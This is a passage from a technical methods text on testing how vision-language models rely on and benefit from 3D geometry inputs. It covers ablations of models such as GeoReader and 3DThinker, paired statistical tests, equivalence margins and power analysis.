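The two measures give four combinations:

| | High benefit | Low benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliance** | Keep the geometry in training and in use. | Keep supplying it to this model, but try training the next one without it. |
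| **Low reliance** | Keep it in training. It may be possible to leave it out in use. | Drop it, or find a better way to connect it. |

The patch coordinates in Qwen3-VL-2B had high reliance (64 points) and low benefit (0.3). Some developers aim for something close to the opposite, low reliance with high benefit. *3D-IDE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict depth from its image features, then discarded the part that makes the prediction. In use, the model receives only video. On ScanRefer, a benchmark about scanned rooms, it found 60.9% of described objects, compared with 53.7% for a baseline without the extra training objectives.

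### GT-VLM and GeoReader

For both GT-VLM and GeoReader, the researchers also fine-tuned the same base model without geometry. The table shows the scores from this training alongside the ablation results from the previous section, using VSI-Bench for GT-VLM and MindCube-Tiny for GeoReader.

| Model and ablation | G | A | N | Reliance | Benefit | N − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-VLM, all geometry zeroed | 67.42 | 58.54 | 63.34 | 8.88 | 4.08 | 4.80 |
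| GT-VLM, all geometry from another scene | 67.42 | 63.52 | 63.34 | 3.90 | 4.08 | −0.18 |
| GT-VLM, camera and register tokens from another scene | 67.42 | 63.28 | 66.90 | 4.14 | 0.52 | 3.62 |
| GeoReader, geometry zeroed | 89.2 | 77.2 | 68.6 | 12.0 | 20.6 | −8.6 |
| GeoReader, poses shuffled | 89.2 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 5.5 |

Zeroing GT-VLM's geometry causes an 8.88-point drop, more than twice the geometry's benefit. Substituting geometry from another scene causes a drop almost equal to the benefit, but that may be a coincidence, because two different effects are involved and they needn't be the same size. The wrong room can mislead the model, which raises reliance, and a model trained without geometry can learn to compensate, which lowers benefit.

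Giving the model the wrong camera and register tokens lowers its score by 4.14 points, but a version trained without them scores only 0.52 points lower than the full model. A version trained with no geometry scores 63.34, and one trained with only the local patches scores 66.90, so the patches alone provide 3.56 of the 4.08 points of benefit. Yet replacing the full model's patches with another scene's lowers its score by only 0.82 points. Apparently the two sets of tokens carry much of the same useful information, and a model that has both comes to depend mainly on the camera and register tokens. Xun and colleagues didn't report a version trained with only those tokens, so we don't know whether they could replace the patches just as well.

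Results on All-Angles, a benchmark of questions about several views of a scene, aren't clear evidence that the camera and register tokens are worth keeping. Leaving them out of training lowered the score by 4.22 points, from 57.41 to 53.19. But a design that kept them and merged the local patches into the image tokens scored 51.69, and one that kept them and compressed the patches more strongly scored 54.13. Nearly any change to the design lowered the score by three to six points, so either a high score depends on the exact combination, or the full model's single training run happened to do well on this benchmark.

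### Why GeoReader does better than a model that never had geometry

Surprisingly, GeoReader still scores 77.2% with its camera poses zeroed, 8.6 points more than the same base model trained without geometry. The gap has a standard error of about 2 points on the 1,050 questions, so sampling error can't easily explain it.

GeoReader's zeroing keeps the learned placeholders, which explains why the score doesn't collapse, but not why it exceeds 68.6%. Some MindCube questions state how far the camera turned between photographs, but that alone wouldn't explain the higher score, because the model trained without geometry reads the same text. The most likely explanation is that training with correct poses taught the language model how to reason about viewpoints, and that it can apply some of this to the photographs and text. If so, a developer could train with poses, leave them out when using the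 model, and keep 8.6 of the 20.6 points.

The difference between the two models may have more mundane causes. GeoReader processes the images and question once to set how strongly it uses the geometry, then continues with one extra token per photograph. The comparison model has neither this step nor the extra tokens. Training a version with the extra tokens but no poses would show whether the tokens help by themselves. The difference could also come from chance variation in training.

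Li and colleagues also connected the camera poses to the same base model in several other ways. The benefit varied enormously:

| How the model receives the poses | Accuracy (%) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Through an encoder trained only on the questions | 54.7 | −13.9 |
| Through a pretrained encoder, scaled by one learned number | 68.5 | −0.1 |
| Added to every image token | 73.8 | 5.2 |
| Through a pretrained encoder, inserted directly | 78.6 | 10.0 |
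| As a written description in the prompt | 81.0 | 12.4 |
| Through the full GeoReader design | 89.2 | 20.6 |

If the team had tried only the encoder in the top row, they might have concluded that camera poses harm the model. A low benefit is therefore evidence against one way of supplying geometry, but only weak evidence that the geometry itself is unhelpful.

The annotated poses in these experiments could give the model information it couldn't reliably get from the photographs. When a geometry encoder estimated the poses from the photographs instead, GeoReader scored 81.1% and the benefit fell to 12.5 points. On six other benchmarks, also with estimated geometry, the benefit was 2.9 points on questions that need metric geometry and about 1.4 points over all 23,019 questions.

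### A removal test with an unclear method

It isn't always clear which of the two quantities a published comparison measures. The supplement to *3D-IDE* reports a test of 3DRS, a model that adds 3D coordinates to its image tokens, using depth maps and camera poses. Without these inputs, the model's score fell from 62.9% to 56.95% on ScanRefer and from 60.4 to 55.8 on Multi3DRefer, where a description may match no object, one or several.

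Part of the drop on Multi3DRefer came from the model answering more often that no object matched. Its score rose from 79.4 to 85.2 when the room held similar objects but none fitted the description, and fell from 57.0 to 49.0 when exactly one object fitted.

According to the supplement, the researchers removed the inputs "at inference", which would make the drops a measure of reliance. The scores suggest otherwise. The researchers also trained a model of their own with no 3D inputs and one added objective, which pulls its internal features towards those of a frozen 3D network. This is essentially how 3DRS trains. The two sets of scores almost coincide:

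| | ScanRefer, lenient | ScanRefer, strict | Multi3DRefer, lenient | Multi3DRefer, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DRS without 3D inputs | 56.95 | 50.83 | 55.8 | 51.1 |
| Model trained without 3D inputs | 56.9 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 51.1 |

A model that lost an input after training would be unlikely to match one trained without it so closely on all four measures. So the team probably retrained 3DRS without the input, and the loss of about six points on ScanRefer probably reflects the benefit of training with it. The paper doesn't confirm this, so the interpretation is uncertain.

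The main paper has the same problem with Video-3D-LLM, which 3DRS builds on. One passage attributes the model's scores to removing the 3D inputs during inference, while another presents the same scores as a reproduction of the model without its geometry mechanism.

| Benchmark | With 3D inputs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ScanRefer (finding an object) | 58.1 | 53.7 |
| Multi3DRefer (finding any number of objects) | 58.0 | 46.0 |
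| Scan2Cap (describing an object) | 83.8 | 31.5 |
| ScanQA (answering questions) | 102.1 | 99.7 |
| SQA3D (answering questions) | 58.6 | 58.6 |

The collapse on Scan2Cap seems to come from removing the geometry at test time. The score of 31.5 is about what a video model with no 3D training gets (31.0), and a model trained to write these descriptions from video alone should do better. Adding the single objective described above raised the score to 77.7.

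The SQA3D result is easier to interpret because the 3D inputs made no measurable difference under either reading. Many SQA3D questions can be answered from the text, so the result provides little evidence about how the model treats geometry when a question requires it.

### PAVE: a strong model with video alone

In *PAVE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made the comparison deliberately. They first fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a VLM that reads video, on ScanQA and SQA3D with the video alone. Its answers exactly matched the reference on 27.4% of ScanQA questions and 55.8% of SQA3D questions, slightly better than the 27.0% and 55.6% scored by LLaVA-3D, a specialised 3D model. Adding features computed from the images, depth maps and camera poses raised the scores to 29.1% and 59.0%.

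The benefit was therefore 1.7 points on ScanQA and 3.2 on SQA3D. Comparing the final model with LLaVA-3D instead would have combined the gain from the 3D features with the gain from a better base model. Even the 1.7 and 3.2 points may overstate what geometry contributes, because the added features also include image features from another encoder. Comparing the final model with a version that has those image features but no depth or poses would show how much the geometry itself adds.

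The team repeated the ScanQA comparison with two other base models:

| Base model | Video only (%) | Video and 3D features (%) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.4 | 29.1 | 1.7 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 21.6 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 20.5 | 23.1 | 2.6 |

The strongest video model gained the least, possibly because it already recovers some of the geometry from the video. With only three models, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison whenever the base model changes.

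### What the two training runs must share

**Data.** Both models have to be trained on the same examples. GT-VLM's base model scored 53.60 on VSI-Bench before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without geometry added 9.74 points, and geometry added another 4.08. If the final model had been compared only with the original base model, all 13.82 points would have seemed to come from geometry. GeoReader's encoder was also trained on written descriptions of the camera's movement, which were missing from the training of the model without geometry. To check whether this mattered, Li and colleagues trained a model without geometry on such descriptions too. It scored 67.0%, slightly below the 68.6% without them, so the extra text doesn't explain GeoReader's advantage.

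Xun and colleagues trained every version for 72,000 steps on the same examples in the same order. A model given the geometry could still score higher only because it learns faster. Plotting the scores with and without geometry during training would show whether the gap is closing.

**Parameters and sequence length.** A geometry channel usually adds weights and tokens, which may improve results regardless of what they contain. For a typical prompt with two All-Angles images, GT-VLM processes 681 tokens, compared with 377 without the geometry. The version that merges local patches into the image tokens needs only 411, and it still scored 66.61 on VSI-Bench, 3.27 points above the model without geometry. So most of the benefit on VSI-Bench doesn't depend on the longer sequence.

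The PAVE experiments with the 0.5B model separate the effects of extra parameters and longer sequences more cleanly. Inserting the 3D features as extra tokens raised the ScanQA score from 20.5% to 23.0%. This required no more trainable parameters than using video alone, but nearly nine times the computation. Adding the features to the existing video tokens gave 23.1%, with the same sequence length but 6.3 million more trainable parameters. Neither extra parameters nor a longer sequence can therefore fully explain the gain. The strictest control is to train the complete geometry model on geometry from the wrong scenes throughout, so that it has the same number of weights and tokens but never receives the correct geometry.

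Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can give different scores. Xun and colleagues used one seed per version. Li and colleagues report one score per design, and the scores for two of their designs suggest that the variation may be large. Inserting the encoder's output directly gave 78.6%, while multiplying it by one learned number first gave 68.5%. That number started at 1, so the two designs were identical at the start of training, and the ten-point difference is hard to attribute to the design alone.

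If σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and each version has n runs, then

standard error of the benefit = σ × √(2/n)

Suppose that σ is 0.5 points for GT-VLM, which is only a guess. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. The overall benefit of 4.08 points is much larger than that, but the 0.52 points from the camera and register tokens is smaller. It would take about eight runs of each version for 0.52 points to reach two standard errors.

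## Interpreting a result of no change

When Li and colleagues tested GeoReader, they ran similar ablations on 3DThinker, a VLM that other researchers had trained to form a 3D representation of a scene before answering. GeoReader lost up to 26 points. On the same 1,050 MindCube-Tiny questions, 3DThinker's score barely moved:

| 3DThinker's latents | Correct answers of 1,050 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
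| Its own | 658 | 62.7 |
| Zeroed | 660 | 62.9 |
| From another question | 646 | 61.5 |

Latents are vectors that the model generates in place of words. According to *Think with 3D* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 3DThinker starts its response with 12 latents, computing each from the photographs, the question and the previous latents. It then reasons in words and answers. During training, a small network called a projector converted the latents into features, and a loss term penalised the difference between these and the features that VGGT computes from the same photographs. After training, the model runs without VGGT.

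Li and colleagues conclude that 3DThinker's answers barely depend on its latents. That is probably right for the model they tested, but the latents differ from an ordinary geometry channel because the model generates them from photographs that stay in its input. Destroying them therefore removes only information that is also in the rest of the input. Li and colleagues also tested the model after only the first of its two training stages, because the final weights are not public. In the second stage, reinforcement learning raised the score to 75.2%, partly by rewarding latents that matched VGGT. This training may have made the answers depend more on the latents.

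The result also does not show that the 3D training was useless. The first-stage model scored 54.1% without the loss that ties the latents to VGGT, 8.6 points lower than with it. Learning to produce the latents may have improved the rest of the network, in which case the model would benefit greatly from the training while relying little on the latents themselves. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, since a version of the two-stage model that produced its latents after the answer, too late to influence it, still scored 74.3%. However, the size of the benefit depends on the comparison, because the same base model scored 68.6% when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it without geometry.

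Each of the next six controls rules out one explanation for an unchanged score. Their order matters because if an early one fails, the later results are meaningless.

### Check that the ablation reached the model

An ablation can leave a score exactly unchanged because of a bug or because the model rarely uses the ablated part. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) found an example of the second in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, which tested four models whose latents represent parts of an image. One of them, ILVR, scored 83.9% on GQA whether it had its own latents, zeros, noise, latents from another image or no latents. ILVR had generated latents for only 1.1% of the questions, so there was almost nothing to ablate.

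A tester can rule out this explanation by comparing the model's internal states, or the probabilities it assigns to the next word, with and without the ablation. These should differ from the point of the intervention onwards. Li and colleagues don't report such a check for 3DThinker. At least 12 questions had a different outcome after the swap, but that isn't proof. The answers without the swap came from a file released with the model and the answers with it came from a new run, so different software or hardware could account for some of the changes.

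The replacement latents also have to differ from the originals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, found that the latents of three other models became nearly identical across questions and tasks as the models generated more of them. If 3DThinker's latents are like this, swapping them between questions changes very little, and the score should stay the same even if the model relies on them. Computing the similarity between each original and its replacement would show whether this is the case, and setting the latents to zero instead of swapping them avoids the problem.

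### Run a positive control

A positive control is a model or task known to need positional information. If the ablation doesn't lower the control's score, an unchanged score elsewhere is not evidence that a model ignores that information.

GeoReader is a partial control for 3DThinker. Both start from the same base model, and GeoReader's large drops show that MindCube-Tiny can reveal reliance on geometry. But GeoReader receives its geometry as input, and its shuffle exchanged camera poses among the photographs of a single question, so its drops don't show that zeroing or swapping latents would reveal reliance in a model that generates its own.

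Viveiros and colleagues built a closer control with LanteRn, a model whose latents represent a cropped region of the image. They trained one version on ordinary images and another on images with that region masked, so that only the latents contained what the question asked about. They supplied different latents at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Latents supplied | Ordinary images | Region masked |
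|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 75 |
| From another image | 78 | 61 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 |

The replacements that had no effect on the first version lowered the second version's scores by 14 to 16 points. This shows that the method can detect reliance on latents, so the flat scores in the first column are informative. A comparable control for 3DThinker would fine-tune it on photographs with missing regions while still training its latents to match VGGT features from the complete photographs.

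Another of their experiments shows how a null result can mislead even when the method works. They trained LanteRn on puzzles with Tetris-like shapes, in which the model had to rotate one shape in the same way as another. It solved 86% of the puzzles with correct latents, made from a picture of the rotation, and 25%, which is chance, with zeros. With latents it generated itself, it solved only 33%. Someone who only compared the model's own latents with zeros would have measured a reliance of 8 points, even though correct latents raised accuracy by 61 points. The difference was small because the model's own latents were poor, not because it had learned to ignore latents.

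Supplying correct latents distinguishes these two explanations. On VisCoT, which most of the four models had trained on, correct latents raised no model's score by more than 4 points, so poor latents weren't the main problem there. The same test would be harder with 3DThinker, because its projector converts latents into VGGT features, not the reverse.

### Ablate redundant routes together

3DThinker may not need its latents when it has the photographs, even if it can use them. To test this, one could let the model generate its latents, block all later tokens from attending to the photographs, and compare the model's performance with real and zeroed latents. If it does better with the real ones, they contain information it can use. Blocking the photographs is a large distribution shift, but it affects both conditions.

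Li, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on Monet, another model that generates latents. They gave it the latents without the image and asked 30 new questions about the same regions. Monet did worse than guessing from the text, although it answered 77% correctly with the image. Thirty questions is a very small sample, but the result is no evidence that the latents could replace the image.

A less obvious route is through the latent positions themselves. Li and colleagues fed a zero vector into 3DThinker at each latent step, but these positions still attend to the photographs and the question in every layer. By the upper layers, they may again contain information about the scene that later tokens can attend to.

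Zeroing also leaves intact the markers that open and close the block of latents. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested the latents, their markers and the response format separately. It linked the gains from this kind of training to the markers, the format and changes in attention to the image, rather than to the latents' contents. Viveiros and colleagues removed the latent positions by inserting the closing marker straight after the opening one, which stops the model from rebuilding information there but keeps the markers.

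Removing the latents can also lower a model's score even when the model doesn't use their content. An early version of Monet scored 70.2% on GQA with its own latents, 33.1% with none and 33.8% with zeros, but 69.8% with latents from another image. It evidently needed plausible latents, but not ones from the right image. A tester who had tried only zeros would have wrongly reported that the model relied heavily on the latents' content.

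### Count the answers that changed

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing a language model often changed its accuracy by no more than 2% while changing 5% or more of its answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) collected 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of them, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers became wrong and another 34 became right.

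A score can stay the same because gains and losses cancel out, and counting the changed answers can rule this out. 3DThinker's totals were 658 and 660 correct answers, so anywhere from 2 to 782 answers could have switched between right and wrong. Li and colleagues don't report how many did. A tester should also count changes from one wrong option to another, which don't affect the score.

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the ablation. 3DThinker writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision model, measures how often this happens by rerunning the unaltered model with different batch sizes and data orders. If a rerun changes 45 answers, an ablation that changes 50 is little evidence that the ablation itself had an effect.

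Formatting failures should be counted separately from wrong answers. When Viveiros and colleagues disturbed the latents of Monet's final version, the model sometimes stopped before answering, so they added a phrase prompting it to finish. Li and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, so some of the 12 answers lost in the swap may have been invalid.

### Repeat the shuffle

The swap used a single fixed assignment of latents to questions. Each donor question came from a different scene and had a different correct option. This is a good design because latents that pointed to a particular option would point to a wrong one after the swap. A tester could also check how often the new answers match the donor's correct option.

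But a single assignment might be unusually harmless or harmful by chance. Repeating the shuffle rules out that explanation by showing how much the score depends on which donor each question received. If nine more assignments gave between 640 and 665 correct answers, 646 would be unremarkable. If all nine gave between 643 and 649, the drop would be small but probably real.

### Split the results by question type

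A stable average can hide opposite effects. MindCube-Tiny has 200 questions in which the camera turns on the spot, 600 in which it moves among the objects and 250 in which it moves around them. The intact 3DThinker answered 88, 389 and 181 of these correctly. If zeroing had made it answer 24 fewer questions correctly in the second group and 26 more in the third, the total would still have been 660, but accuracy would have fallen by 4 percentage points in the second group and risen by 10 in the third.

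Chen and colleagues found that the loss tying the latents to VGGT raised accuracy by 9.0 points on the turning questions, 9.7 on the "among" questions and 5.6 on the "around" questions. If the gain came from what the latents contain, ablating them should lower accuracy more on the first two groups. Li and colleagues report only the total for each ablation, so their results don't show whether this happens.

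The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results. With three groups and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

### Intervals for paired answers

The score may have fallen by a small amount that the test could not detect. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about ±4.1 points around the difference between 658 and 660. But both runs used the same questions, and most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions were in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing the answers question by question.

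Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to right, and n the number of questions. Then

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Since the number of changes is unknown, the table shows the intervals, in points, for four possible values. Negative numbers mean the score rose.

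| Answers that changed correctness (b + c) | Drop with zeros | Drop with swapped latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.03 to 0.64 | 0.31 to 1.97 |
| 52 | −1.54 to 1.16 | −0.20 to 2.49 |
| 200 | −2.83 to 2.45 | −1.50 to 3.78 |
| 490 | −4.32 to 3.94 | −2.99 to 5.27 |

With 52 changes, the margin is about ±1.35 points, a third of the unpaired margin. The margin in the last row matches the unpaired one because that row is close to what two unrelated sets of answers would produce.

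McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for paired answers, uses only the answers that changed:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the ablation has no net effect, b and c should differ only by chance, and χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For zeroing, b − c is −2, so χ² can't exceed 2 however many answers changed. For the swap, b − c is 12, and the drop is statistically significant if fewer than 38 answers changed. An exact version of the test, which is better for small counts, requires 30 or fewer. A reader therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the swap had an effect, but anyone with the two lists of answers could quickly count how many changed.

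These intervals still leave out some uncertainty. They assume that the questions are independent, but answers to questions about the same photograph are likely to be right or wrong together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. The intervals also leave out the variation between shuffles.

### Equivalence and power

A non-significant McNemar test doesn't show that the effect is zero, because a test with few enough examples would find almost nothing significant. A claim of no change needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a chosen margin. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Both are significant if the 90% confidence interval for the drop lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

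The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since any null result will pass with a wide enough margin. For 3DThinker, 2 points would be reasonable, about a quarter of the 8.6 points that the 3D loss added. If 52 answers changed in each ablation, the 90% interval for zeroing would run from −1.32 to 0.94 points and pass. For the swap, it would run from 0.01 to 2.27 and fail, but the ordinary test would not find a significant drop either, so the result would be inconclusive. If only 20 answers changed, the swap's drop would be both statistically significant and smaller than the margin.

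Zeroing the latents didn't take away the whole 8.6-point gain from the 3D loss, however many answers changed. Even if 782 had changed, the 95% interval for zeroing would end at a drop of only 5.0 points.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. A common target is 80%, and for paired answers the smallest drop that reaches it is roughly

smallest detectable drop = 2.8 × √(d / n)

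where d is the fraction of answers expected to change correctness. With 1,050 questions, this is about 1.9 points if 5% change and 3.9 points if 20% do. To detect a drop of 1 point with 5% changing, a tester would need about 3,900 questions.

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The tester assumes a drop and a rate of agreement between the two runs, generates many artificial sets of answers, and counts how often McNemar's test finds the drop. A pilot run can supply the rate of agreement. The assumed drop should be the smallest one that would matter. Card and colleagues warn against using the observed drop instead. This would be especially misleading for a null result, because an observed drop near zero always gives low power, even if the test could reliably detect a drop that matters.

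If power is too low and no more questions are available, sampling several answers to each question can help. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For models that answer immediately, the probability the model assigns to the correct option can replace repeated sampling. 3DThinker reasons before answering, so it would need repeated sampling.

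Viveiros and colleagues' tests show why sample size matters for null results. For each model and benchmark, they tested whether the model's own latents beat each replacement, and concluded that the model relied on them only if they beat every one. None of the 18 combinations passed. This strict requirement makes a null result more likely, and so does a small sample. If 5% of answers changed, a single comparison on their smallest benchmark, which has 191 questions, would reliably detect only drops of about 4.5 points or more. On VisCoT, which has 3,000 questions, it would detect drops as small as 1.1 points, so the VisCoT results are much stronger evidence.

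### Why attention and probes can't settle it

Li and colleagues also measured how the tokens of the final answer divided their attention among the geometry, the photographs, the question and any reasoning text. They used three questions, one of each type, picked without looking at the attention. Averaged over layers, GeoReader's geometry tokens received 33.8%, 27.7% and 32.3% of the attention, while 3DThinker's latents received 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.4%.

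The contrast agrees with the ablations, but the two models are set up differently. 3DThinker writes reasoning between its latents and its answer, so the latents could influence the answer through that text even if the answer doesn't attend to them directly. GeoReader writes no reasoning, and its geometry tokens come after the question, just before the answer. Each geometry token also includes the learned placeholder, so attention to the token isn't necessarily attention to the camera pose.

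A small average attention to the latents can hide a strong connection. Both models have 36 layers with 16 attention heads each. If one head in one layer gave all its attention to the latents and the others gave none, the average would be 1/576, or 0.17%. Plotting each layer separately, as Li and colleagues do, makes this easier to spot, but the plots still average over heads. Attention weights also don't account for the length of the vectors they multiply, so a small weight on a long vector can affect the output more than a large weight on a short one.

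In Viveiros and colleagues' measurements, latents received more attention when they were empty. The share of attention that LanteRn's answer tokens gave to the latents rose from 0.24% to 1.43% when zeros replaced them. The other two models measured showed smaller increases. If attention were a measure of use, these results would mean that the models used empty latents more than their own.

Probes have a different weakness, because they can use information from outside the latents. Chen and colleagues converted 3DThinker's latents into point clouds that roughly resemble the scenes, which suggests that the latents encode geometry. But the projector they used also receives the image features, so much of the shape may come from the images. Running the projector with zeroed latents would show how much. In one failure, the point cloud had a wall on the wrong side and the model's answer was also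 wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to the faulty reconstruction, but both came from the same two photographs, and the two errors could have arisen independently.

As with any probe, even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the model uses the information. The interventions are better evidence of whether it does, and they support the fairly narrow conclusion that the first-stage 3DThinker's overall accuracy on MindCube-Tiny depends little, if at all, on what its latents contain while the photographs are available.

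### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Score unchanged, and internal states unchanged too | None. The ablation didn't reach the model. |
| Score unchanged, and the positive control doesn't drop either | None. The test can't detect reliance. |
| Score unchanged, but the interval includes drops that would matter | Inconclusive. |
| Interval within the margin, and the positive control drops | On these questions, with the other inputs intact, overall accuracy doesn't depend on the channel's contents by more than the margin. |
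| The same, and no more answers change than in a rerun | The contents have little detectable influence on the answers. |
| Score unchanged, but many more answers change than in a rerun | The model responds to the ablation, but the correct contents give no net advantage. |
| No drop from either of two routes alone, but a large drop from both together | The model can use either route when the other is missing. |
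| Zeros lower the score, but contents from another scene don't | The model needs plausible input there. There is no evidence that it needs the right input. |
| A drop on questions that need geometry, hidden by gains elsewhere | The model relies on the channel for those questions. |
| Score unchanged, but a model trained without the channel does worse | Training with the channel helps, possibly without any need for it in use. |

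### What to report

- The exact model and training stage, and whether the channel's contents come from outside or from the model itself.
- What replaced the contents, at which point in the model, and what stayed in place, such as markers and positions.
- Evidence that the ablation changed the model's internal states, and how similar the replacements were to the originals.
- A fresh run of the intact model under the same conditions, with the number of answers that change between two such runs.
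- The result of the positive control, and how it differs from the main test.
- The numbers of answers that went from right to wrong, from wrong to right and from one wrong option to another, along with invalid answers.
- The drop with a paired interval that allows for related questions, the equivalence margin and when the tester chose it, and the smallest drop the test could reliably detect.
- The number of shuffles and the spread of scores between them.
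- Scores by question type, including types that don't need geometry.
- The answers to every question in every condition, so that others can calculate whatever is missing.

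## Results for models given point clouds, coordinates and camera poses

3DThinker generates its own geometry, so a tester can only replace vectors whose meaning is unclear. When a model receives a point cloud, coordinates or camera poses as input, the tester knows what each number stands for and can often predict which wrong answer a change should produce. But these models use geometry in several places, and what a test measures depends on where the geometry is changed.

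### What a tester can disturb

| Part of the input | How to disturb it | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Point coordinates | Zero them, add noise or move the whole cloud | The answers depend on the numbers, or on the frame in which they were measured |
| Match between coordinates and appearance | Exchange coordinates among points or patches | The model links what it sees to where it is |
| Token order | Reorder the tokens, each with its own coordinates | The language model uses the order |
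| Object identifiers | Exchange the labels of objects | The model keeps track of which object is which |
| Camera pose | Supply another viewpoint | The answers depend on where the viewer stands |
| Frame order | Reverse or shuffle the views of a scene | The answers depend on the sequence of views |

*Pts3D-LLM* (2025) describes a model in which most of these parts are easy to separate. The model cuts 32 views of a room into patches, uses depth to find the 3D location of each patch, and builds each token as a sum:

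token = appearance + local shape + position encoding

An image encoder supplies each patch's appearance features. Another encoder reads the room's point cloud, and the model gives each patch the shape features of the nearest point. The patch's coordinates also determine its position encoding. The model therefore uses the coordinates twice, and if a tester shuffles only the position encodings, each patch still gets the shape features of the correct location.

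In other models, the coordinates may not reach the language model at all. *EgoAlign* (2026) points out that an encoder may lose the points' locations when it compresses a point cloud into a few tokens, so its own model adds the average coordinates of each token's points back in. Without that step, moving the points might not change the output, even if the language model could have used their locations had it received them.

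Swapping object labels can also cause scoring errors. If a model answers with labels such as "object 2" and a tester swaps the labels of the two chairs in the invented room, a model that understands the room perfectly will give the other label. The tester will mark that answer wrong unless the answer key changes too.

### Reordering 3D tokens

Pts3D-LLM compared token orders on three tasks: finding a described object (ScanRefer and Multi3DRefer), describing a given object (Scan2Cap) and answering questions (ScanQA and SQA3D). It scaled the scores so that the released Video-3D-LLM, which its model extends, gets 100. One version of the model keeps all 6,272 patch tokens of the video. The other samples 4,096 of them as points, spread over both the room and the viewpoints. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

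| Tokens and order | Finding | Describing | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, grouped by object | 101.4 (±0.63) | 100.0 (±0.74) | 99.8 (±0.17) |
| Points, in video order | 99.4 (±0.36) | 96.6 (±0.16) | 99.7 (±0.77) |
| Points, as sampled | 97.5 (±0.42) | 89.2 (±3.14) | 96.4 (±0.72) |
| Points, random | 97.5 (±0.10) | 84.9 (±8.36) | 96.2 (±0.70) |
| Video, normal order | 102.8 (±0.70) | 98.8 (±1.52) | 100.3 (±0.56) |
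| Video, random | 99.4 (±0.18) | 93.5 (±1.83) | 96.2 (±0.69) |

Grouping by object puts the tokens inside each detected object's box next to each other, after the rest of the scene. The sampling algorithm returns points in an essentially random order, which explains why the third and fourth rows are similar. In the random conditions, the team drew a new order every time the model processed a scene.

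The largest gap is in describing objects, where random order averaged 84.9 and grouping by object averaged 100.0. The paper reports averages over five runs, but its appendix lists only three for random order. On the same scale, those three scored 91.9, 89.6 and 73.2. Without the last one, the average would be 90.7 and the gap would shrink from 15.1 points to 9.3. The stated spread of 8.36 is also low, since the usual formula for a small sample gives about 10.2. Random order probably does make descriptions worse, but three runs are too few to tell by how much, or how often training goes as badly as it did in the third.

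The paper doesn't explicitly say whether the team retrained the model for each order, but they almost certainly did. The runs have different random seeds, and the raw CIDEr score for descriptions ranged from 53.9 to 75.4 in random order. Reshuffling the input to one fixed model would be unlikely to change its benchmark average that much. If the team did retrain the model, the table measures the benefit of training with a stable order, not how much a trained model relies on one.

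With or without retraining, a drop in the random conditions shows that the model uses token order, not that it uses the coordinates. Each token keeps its position encoding when it moves, so a model that used only the coordinates would score the same in any order. The order therefore supplies something the coordinates don't fully replace, perhaps which patches came from the same frame. Grouping by object also adds information, because a detector has already identified which patches belong together. A test of the coordinates would keep the order and swap the position encodings and shape features among the tokens.

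The team compared versions with and without the shape features, keeping position encodings in both. Adding the features raised the score for finding objects from 100.4 to 102.8. The score for answering questions went from 100.1 to 100.3, well within the spread between runs. The form of the position encoding can matter about as much as the shape features. *Qwen-3D* (2026) reports that two ways of putting 3D coordinates into rotary encoding scored 49.9% and 53.5% at finding described objects.

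### Removing one cue at a time from a map

In *Geospatial Vector Geometry as a Native Spatial Modality for Vision-Language Models*, Fei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a trained model by removing one geometric cue at inference, leaving its other inputs and its weights unchanged. Their model, GeoVec-VLM, works on maps rather than rooms, so its geometry is two-dimensional. It receives an image of street blocks and the outline of each block as a polygon. It converts each outline into a sequence of tokens that alternate between corners and the boundary segments between them.

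The team made three interventions:

- Removing placement deletes the positions of the blocks and their corners in the frame that all blocks share. Each block keeps its shape.
- Removing corner geometry moves all of a block's corners to its centre and deletes the angles at which the boundary turns. The model still knows how the blocks are arranged, and how long each stretch of boundary is and which way it runs.
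- Removing identifiers deletes the labels that say which part and which ring of a polygon a token belongs to. The order of the tokens and the links between neighbours remain.

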